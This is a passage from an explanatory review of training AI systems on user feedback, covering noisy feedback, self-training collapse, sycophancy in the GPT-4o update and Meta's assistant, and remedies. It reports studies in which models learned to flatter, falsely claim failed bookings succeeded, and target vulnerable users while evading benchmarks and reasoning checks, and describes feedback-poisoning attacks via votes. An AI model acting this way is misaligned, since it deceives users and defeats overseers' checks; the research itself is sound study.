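| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | -19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
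| Requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint gave the best results of the three training sets on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions closely. A simpler method, which rewarded answers that users had praised and penalised those they had complained about, also left Vicuna below its starting score on WildBench, at 24.3.

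Some of the noise comes from the software that detects feedback. In the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Two researchers agreed fairly well on the same task (a kappa of 0.70), so a better model could probably find more.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the model judges, which often overlook repairs made with feedback. In a test with planted errors, feedback raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. Yet the judge preferred the revision made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with it 27.2% of the time, calling the rest ties. These oversights may help explain why the reward model that Liu and colleagues used didn't favour the answers written with the complaint. They explain less about the WildBench results, because its questions are new requests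 with no complaint to resolve. A complaint therefore seems to be good evidence about the answer that caused it, but less reliable evidence about how a model should answer other users.

### Learning every night for up to a year

Liu and colleagues trained each model once. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how errors build up when a model trains every night on the attempts that a judge accepted during the day. The main experiments worked like this:

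1. By day, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempts 30 shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.
2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt in words.
3. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
4. At night, training updates the model's adapter on these lessons and replays recent ones.
5. The model takes regular exams on 50 tasks it never learns from, scored from 0 to 100.

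Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, most of them for 14 days and some for a year. The first experiment compared five conditions, with four or five complete lives each:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
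| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| None | No learning | 14 |

When the model judged itself, it at first learned about as fast as with the true outcome, then lost most of its gains. Without the user's words, it averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In five year-long lives where it also had the user's words, it peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A life judged by the true outcome ended the year at 61. Four adapter designs failed to stop the decline.

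One possible reason is that a model's confidence makes its mistakes harder to detect. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) analyses a related method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30%, the method rewards the wrong answer and not the right one, so 90% of its reward decisions are wrong. Kongsilp's self-judging models accepted many failures, which made up 17% to 47% of their lessons, but this share did not differ clearly between the self-judging lives that ended well and those that ended badly. The self-judging lives also included second attempts at failed tasks, while the lives judged by the true outcome did not, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

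The model mainly learned to press the "Buy Now" button. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After training with feedback based on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The simplicity of this skill may explain why a few lessons could teach or destroy it.

### When thanks counts as success

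Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a small frozen model that is given the user's request and reaction but not the result. When the user reacted plainly to each outcome, lives with this judge averaged 40 on day 14, from at most seven lessons each.

The next simulated users behaved more like people. Some gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment. Kongsilp also trained a new reader to imitate a larger model's scores. Two of its five lives reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from one to three cases in which a user gave up politely. One shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 and left after the model bought nothing, writing "thank you so much for trying to help me". The reader gave this the top score with a confidence of 0.92, so only a confidence threshold above that would have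 excluded it.

A more cautious method of interpreting user reactions first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it isn't, the method makes no judgement and the system learns nothing from the attempt. In tests on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of reactions in which users gave up or complained politely for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous method. However, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

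Four of the five lives with the cautious reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, even though only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures.

Nobody knows why they faded. The most obvious possible cause is a lack of lessons, since they had about 2 a day, compared with 20 with the true outcome. But the lives with the first reader had even fewer and mostly kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes limiting a life with the true outcome as judge to two lessons a day, to test whether a lack of lessons is enough to cause the fading.

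### When the user cannot see the outcome

A system that interprets users' feedback perfectly still can't learn from it what the users themselves don't know. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Success depends on a database that the customer never sees, so a customer may sincerely thank the agent for cancelling a booking when the cancellation didn't go through.

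The cautious reader interpreted most of these reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the overall success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%.

The airline tasks were the worst case. In conversations recorded before training, the reader found clear approval after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, which gives a J of -0.24. In some of these tasks the right answer is to refuse the customer's request, and few customers thank an agent for refusing. After training on customers' reactions, the model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. When it was trained on the true outcomes instead, it ended at 35%.

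Overall success also fell, from 23% to 13%, when the true outcome was used as the judge, so bad feedback does not explain the whole decline. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, and the model got much worse at phone-support tasks it never practised. Kongsilp did not run a comparison without training on this benchmark.

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives, the share of failures among a life's lessons had a rank correlation of -0.81 with its final score, where -1 means that more failures always went with a lower score. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the lives judged by the true outcome, the correlation was -0.61. The first night is better evidence, since every life starts at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure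 that night. Six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3, while the other 13 all ended higher.

The study has one author, very small models and no real users. Most conditions had only three to five lives. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop users. The instructions for training the cautious reader included an example almost identical to the loafers conversation, so the reader's good result on that conversation is not an independent test. Larger models may be better at judging themselves. The study gives strong reasons to check what a system learns on its first nights, but its exact numbers probably won't carry over to other systems.

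### Choosing a remedy

Each of the usual remedies deals with some kinds of error and misses others:

| Remedy | Works for | Does not work for |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Polite or vague reactions | Sincere approval of a failure the user can't see |
| Weighting by confidence | Errors that show in the choice itself | Mistakes the system is confident about |
| Losses that assume some labels are wrong | Random errors at a roughly known rate | Errors that favour one side |
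| Pooling similar users | Slips that differ from person to person | Habits that the whole group shares |
| Asking again | Slips and lapses of attention | Misunderstandings, which produce the same answer again |
| Checking against outcomes | Politeness and missing information | Matters of taste, where the user's opinion is the outcome |

**Abstaining** leaves fewer but more reliable lessons. Suppose the success rate with the polite user is 40%, and the judge discards 95% of her thanks for failures but also 40% of her real approval. The number of lessons per 100 attempts then falls from 60 to about 23, and the share of failures among them falls from 40% to 5%. Kongsilp's fading lives suggest that the lost lessons may matter later.

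**Weighting by confidence** keeps a doubtful reaction but lets it count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β, which is separate from the coefficient of the KL penalty. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then

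β = 1 / (1 + exp(-k(θ - D)))

θ is the threshold, and k sets how sharply β drops around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The second, suspicious choice starts with about a twentieth of the first one's influence on the reward model. D depends on the option the person chose, so a choice that avoids a common trap still counts fully.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the method chose the biased answer less often than models trained without it. On the larger dataset, however, the researchers had to use 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the detector's scores were backwards and reverse them. A developer using the method would need similar examples of what users get wrong.

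**Noise-robust losses** correct for random errors on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label is backwards with a known probability ε and replaces the usual DPO loss with this one, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out:

robust loss = ((1 - ε) × loss with the given label - ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 - 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model correctly gives answer A a reward 2 higher than B. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is A and 2.13 if it is B. The robust loss is -0.54 if the label is A and 2.79 if it is B. Since 80% of the labels are A, the robust loss averages 0.8 × (-0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels then contain no information.

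The method depends on a good estimate of the error rate, and one rate can't describe a user who accepts 40% of failures but rejects 10% of successes. Estimating separate rates is possible in principle, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that such estimates can be brittle for reward models. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that some labels are neither correct nor reversed, because the two answers are equally good, and that a method that looks only for reversed labels will still learn from them.

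Pooling similar users, as the clustering methods do, averages out individual mistakes. *PrefMoE* (2026) does this more flexibly, using several small reward models, or experts, and a router that weights them for each comparison. It was trained on labels from 100 people, with extra errors deliberately added. The router can send odd comparisons mostly to a general-purpose expert, which protects the specialised ones.

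**Asking again** reduces mistakes quickly if the errors are independent. Three answers that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority about 90% of the time. If several people answer, a system can also estimate how reliable each person is. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating each person's typical mistakes, until the two agree. The method assumes that people make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when one user answers the same question three times in a minute.

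*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows in theory that a learner does better if it can identify the situations where feedback is biased and concentrate its questions there. If only 5% of situations are affected, a learner that spreads its questions evenly would ask 19 out of 20 in situations where feedback is unbiased.

**Checking against outcomes** is the only remedy here that adds information the user lacked. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. A simulated customer judged one version's conversations as soon as they ended, but judged the other's only after learning whether the purchase met their needs. The study then had 200 people shop with one version or the other for products that had to meet a set requirement, such as a particular screen resolution.

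People first rated the assistant trained on immediate judgments 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on delayed judgments 3.69. After they learned whether their purchases met the assigned requirements, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. They regretted 64% of the purchases made with the first assistant and 23% of those made with the second. This is good evidence that delaying the judgment helps, though the assigned requirements made success unusually easy to check.

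The writing assistant could wait to see whether the client replies with a question that the email should have answered. Kongsilp suggests similar signals for shopping, such as returns and cancelled orders. These signals arrive late, but customers rarely return a product just to be polite.

### When the model of human choice is wrong

Every method that infers a reward from behaviour assumes something about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the method can infer the wrong reward even from accurate data, and more data only increases its confidence in that reward.

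Suppose the owner prefers a wide detour around the laptop, but a chair that the robot hasn't detected blocks the way, so she guides the arm along a closer path. The robot assumes both paths were open and considers two hypotheses: she values the detour 2 units more than the close path, or 2 units less. Each time she chooses the close path, the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis are multiplied by 7.4. Starting from even odds, they reach about 22,000 to 1 after five choices, although she has acted sensibly every time.

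*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that the effects of this kind of mistake vary widely. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and shifts its estimate strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. A mistaken belief about the surroundings can have a similar effect. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that such a belief adds error to the learned reward that asking more questions does not reduce, unlike the error from having too few comparisons.

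A robot can also misread a person's preferences if it is wrong about how far ahead she plans. If she plans only a few steps ahead but the robot assumes she considered the whole route, it will conclude that she likes wherever she ended up. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of decision-making harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. A robot can learn well from a short-sighted person if it accounts for how she plans.

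Theorists disagree about how much errors in the model of a person matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in this model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof constructs a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions in the dataset. They also show that if behaviour changes smoothly enough with the reward, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model lowers this limit. Their experiments, including one with real people playing a lunar-landing game, fitted the more hopeful result.

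Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They show that even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, removes the guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one. But a mistake about how randomly the person chooses does not change the ranking of policies, much as random slips shrink a reward gap without reversing it.

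These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards a system considers might avoid some of them. The coffee robot may therefore be fairly safe, with a few well-chosen features and a familiar desk. The danger is greater when a system uses the learned reward in places the person never saw, where a small error in the reward can lead to very different behaviour. Before moving the robot to another room, its developer could ask the owner to compare a few paths there and check whether the learned reward predicts her answers.

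## Systems that learn to win approval instead of helping

A user who thanks her assistant for bad work accidentally gives it misleading feedback. The problem grows when her approval is itself the reward, because training then favours whatever raises approval, and complimenting her may raise it as much as helping her does. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, and it is the most natural form of reward hacking when users supply the reward.

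### When flattery earns more than honesty

Suppose the writing assistant's user shares a short story with a weak ending. One possible answer explains what is wrong with the ending, and another calls the story deeply moving. The developer combines two rewards. The main one comes from trained raters, and gives the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. The second predicts users' thumbs-up clicks, and gives the two answers 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the combined rewards are

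honest answer: (1 - w) × 1.0 + w × 0.4 = 1 - 0.6w

flattering answer: (1 - w) × 0.6 + w × 0.9 = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. Above that weight, flattery earns more.

Flattery becomes more common well before that point. If the two answers start out equally likely and training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the ideal policy changes like this:

| Weight on thumbs | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery | Share of flattering answers |
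|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 44% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 80% |

At 30%, honesty still earns more, but the assistant flatters its user ten times as often as it did without the thumbs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this in a product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

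The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This account does not support blaming the thumbs signal alone. OpenAI did not say how it weighted the reward signals or describe any test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

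Before release, automated tests showed no problems, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it, but no release test measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would tend to pass it.

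By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, offer volunteers an early test phase and announce even subtle updates. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users control the assistant's personality.

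### What Meta's assistant learned from heart reactions

Meta has published the numbers that are missing from OpenAI's account. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of the Meta AI assistant on the heart reactions that users can add to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. Contented people may simply be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

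A reward model learned to predict hearts from a million messages. The researchers then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness, at a weight of 0.7, and safety, at 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
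| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. It came mostly from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Saying goodbye earned the assistant reward without helping the user. People often give a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The version with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised the assistant for rightly refusing a request.

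The helpfulness reward did not prevent this, even though it had more than twice the weight of the hearts reward. One reason may be that Han and colleagues used a separate set of prompts to train on each reward. It seems that no helpfulness score penalized a needless goodbye on the prompts for hearts.

### How sycophantic current models are

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (October 2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Models have not become significantly more or less sycophantic since 2024.

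The same study found less harm than most researchers expected. It gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Some decided alone and others first talked to a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 surveyed experts, 82% had predicted it would drive people apart. A more sycophantic version removed this benefit but did not push people further apart than deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it. People may also think more calmly about decisions in an experiment than about a quarrel with a partner.

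People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But making a chatbot less flattering than usual does seem to lower approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with either the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini or one of three versions given different instructions. In a separate test that repeatedly pressured the models to accept a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement ended with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for a version told to agree at almost any cost. Yet people were less satisfied with the accurate version than with the ordinary model (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5), and they rated it lower for trust and respect. The two versions told to flatter did not score significantly better than the ordinary model.

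Training for approval would therefore tend to move a frank assistant towards the usual level of flattery, but perhaps not far beyond it. Early users of the GPT-4o update apparently liked a model that flattered more than usual, so the limit may depend on the form of the flattery. The accurate version's instructions changed both its tone and how often it disagreed, so it is also unclear what people disliked about it. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. The emails were easy to write, which may have hidden a difference.

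Human raters are a weaker source of sycophancy than many people assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. This 10.6-point gap was the largest of the three, and the smallest was 1.5 points. Many of the gaps came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was correct. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like better. When users there made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In a collection that asked people from five countries to judge answers with diverse values in mind, the less agreeable answer was favoured by 2.3 points. Of these two collections, Chatbot Arena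 is closer to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in a product.

### Memory as a cause

An assistant can also become more sycophantic after training, when it receives information about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question. On average, the models wrongly agreed with the user 7 percentage points more often when given the profile. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the longer prompt alone did not explain the increase. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

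Tests with real users' histories had similar but more mixed results. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students and tested how models gave personal advice with and without that context. A memory profile drawn from the conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

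The way a system writes its memories seems to affect how sycophantic it becomes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the old conversations, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts facts to save. To reduce it, the paper suggests including the assistant's side of the conversation and summarising the history. For the writing assistant, "keep answers short" is probably a safe note, but "believes her novel is nearly ready to publish" could soften its verdict on the next chapter.

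Scores from different sycophancy tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that one popular benchmark changes the timing and strength of the user's objection together, so a difference in scores could come from either.

### Models that learn to manipulate users

Training on user approval can reward flattery, which is fairly easy to see, but it can also reward lies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they used the conversations that pleased users most as good examples and those that pleased them least as bad ones.

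In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users who felt tempted by drugs or violence approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. The original model had safety training and rarely did such things, but it learned to do them within a few rounds of further training.

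The most troubling result is that when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them bad advice, while advising everyone else properly. It did this even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible.

Training favours such targeting because it can raise the average reward. Suppose good advice earns a reward of 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.3 from the susceptible 2%, while harmful advice earns 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The average reward is 0.790 if everyone gets good advice, 0.116 if everyone gets harmful advice, and 0.802 if only the susceptible 2% get harmful advice. The developer would hardly notice the gain of 0.012 over giving everyone good advice, but harmful advice earns three times as much as good advice from the susceptible users.

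Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the problem, as the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on them as it had before training. Mixing in safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harmful behaviour very little. Reading the model's written reasoning also did little to reveal the problem, because the model usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

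Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to be exploitable and did not test real users. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users reacts this way. A related experiment gives some reason to take simulated approval seriously. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to please simulated customers, voters and social media users, and real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for another.

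Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the four settings with eleven models and a different training method. Their method compares several answers to the same request, so a model can learn only from behaviour it already sometimes produces. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The harm appeared again. Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of -0.84 between size and harm), but more when a general assistant gave advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72).

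Safety training explains the protection better than size does. Two models with 7 billion parameters but no safety training exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chat models did. To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. The results moved most of the way to the therapy pattern only after they had told the model that it was a therapist, described the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in how users wrote. Larger models seem to respond well to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing from a user's writing style that she wants approval. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the much larger models in use today.

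### When the system changes what users want

In these experiments, users' preferences stayed fixed while the model found poor ways to satisfy them. A system can also change the preferences. Suppose the coffee robot keeps carrying cups over the laptop until its owner gives up objecting. Her reactions improve, although the robot still does what she originally disliked.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics to cover this. They write θₜ for the person's state of mind at step t, and let it determine the reward for that step. The obvious objective is then

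total = R(first step, judged with θ₀) + R(second step, judged with θ₁) + …

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores -100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so the system scores highest by converting him, even though he would have objected at the start.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent that but create another problem. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him miserable. A system that follows his original preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

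They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Argument in favour | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she had at the start | The system gains nothing by changing her judgment | She cannot change her mind, and may end up unhappy |
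| Those she would have had without the system | Her views can develop naturally | The system cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Those of each moment, if the system leaves their development alone | Influence is impossible | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Those of the moment, with no planning ahead | The system cannot plan to change her | Clickbait still works, and the system is less capable |
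| Considered preferences that somebody identifies as the right ones | Passing moods and manipulation do not count | Somebody has to decide what they are |
| All those she could come to have, which must all favour the system over its absence | Any influence is clearly for the better | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

None of the eight avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution, but Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. How much the problem matters depends on the product. The coffee robot probably won't change its owner's values in a month, but an assistant that gives someone personal advice for a year might.

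### Testing the remedies

Developers could avoid much of this by relying on expert raters instead of users' approval, but Han and colleagues argue that expert raters follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval can also be a useful measurement even when it is risky as a reward. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant that had not trained on hearts, the predicted change in hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in live tests. Some influence on users is also welcome, since people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want to change.

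**Delayed ratings** help when people learn relevant facts later. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people regretted far fewer purchases when the assistant had trained on judgments made after the outcome was known. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction is based on the same idea, but Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether users return are much harder to predict from individual answers. Delayed ratings also don't help when the system has changed the person who gives them. Once converted, Bob would still rate the conspiracy theories highly a year later. A system that plans over a longer period can take into account that clickbait gradually makes users distrust it, but it also has more time to benefit from influencing them.

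**Mixed rewards** work better with a minimum standard than with weights alone. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. In the short-story example, requiring at least 0.8 on the main reward rules out the flattering answer, however much weight thumbs are given. The rule fails if the flattery also sways the raters and they score the answer 0.85. A mix can also reward both the method and the result. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training only on whether a model changed people's beliefs greatly increased misaligned behaviour, such as fabrication. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward for acceptable methods could make the model both better behaved and more persuasive.

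How well fixed principles work depends on their content and on who applies them. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version using a written constitution. This often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model being trained from lying about bookings, but that model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

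Well-meant principles can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained a small model on rules that either promoted or opposed each one. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers when trained on rules that promoted the values, and in 36.9% when trained on rules that opposed them. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

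*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can make a model less able to change its answer when given a good reason. For example, if a user explains that her story's weak ending is a deliberate parody, the assistant should be able to reconsider its criticism. A sycophancy test therefore needs to include both users who are right to object and users who are wrong.

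## Users who give false feedback on purpose

*Feedback poisoning* is giving false feedback deliberately to change what a system learns. It differs from honest error because the user chooses its target. A vandal may want the writing assistant to produce nonsense because he finds it funny. A seller may want it to recommend his product or call a rival's unsafe, and a political actor may want it to repeat a false story before an election. The most ordinary case is a user who prefers short answers, learns that her ratings help train everyone's assistant, and marks every long answer as terrible, including the ones she found useful.

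False feedback given to a personal robot or adapter affects only the user who gave it, but false feedback in a shared model's training data affects everyone who uses the model. When a method groups similar users, one user's false feedback can distort the reward model for the whole group. Keeping matters of taste in personal adapters therefore removes much of the reason to exaggerate, but it does not protect the factual accuracy of a shared model's answers.

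### What false votes did to a shared model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study revised in 2026, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether votes can change those facts. They used two open models with 7 billion parameters each and reported results mainly for one, Zephyr. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were false and the rest ordinary feedback. Most experiments used KTO, which trains a model on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

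The researchers first wrote false examples directly into the training data, which ordinary users cannot do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open answers, which gave an upper bound on the effect of false user feedback.

They then limited the attacker to sending prompts and voting on the answers, which any user can do. How often the model chose a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a short general-knowledge exam stayed around 60% in the animal experiment, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

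The multiple-choice questions offered two options, so 51% is about what guessing would produce. The model no longer favored the truth, but it didn't clearly favor the false claim either. Answers to open questions were much harder to influence. With up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, and even 5,000 false examples out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. The exception was insecure programming, which appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote after the standard amount of false feedback. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to replace a fact it has learned.

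The researchers call the results with DPO comparable, but the figures were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. They tested few topics and did not test any company's live system, which may have safeguards that outsiders cannot see. The study shows that votes can change what a small model treats as fact, but not how many votes it would take to change a commercial assistant in the same way.

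### Why a large crowd protects rare topics poorly

Honest feedback from thousands of users may not cancel out false feedback from one. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 false examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time. They attribute this to the false examples all training the model in the same direction, while most honest feedback concerns other topics and does not counteract them.

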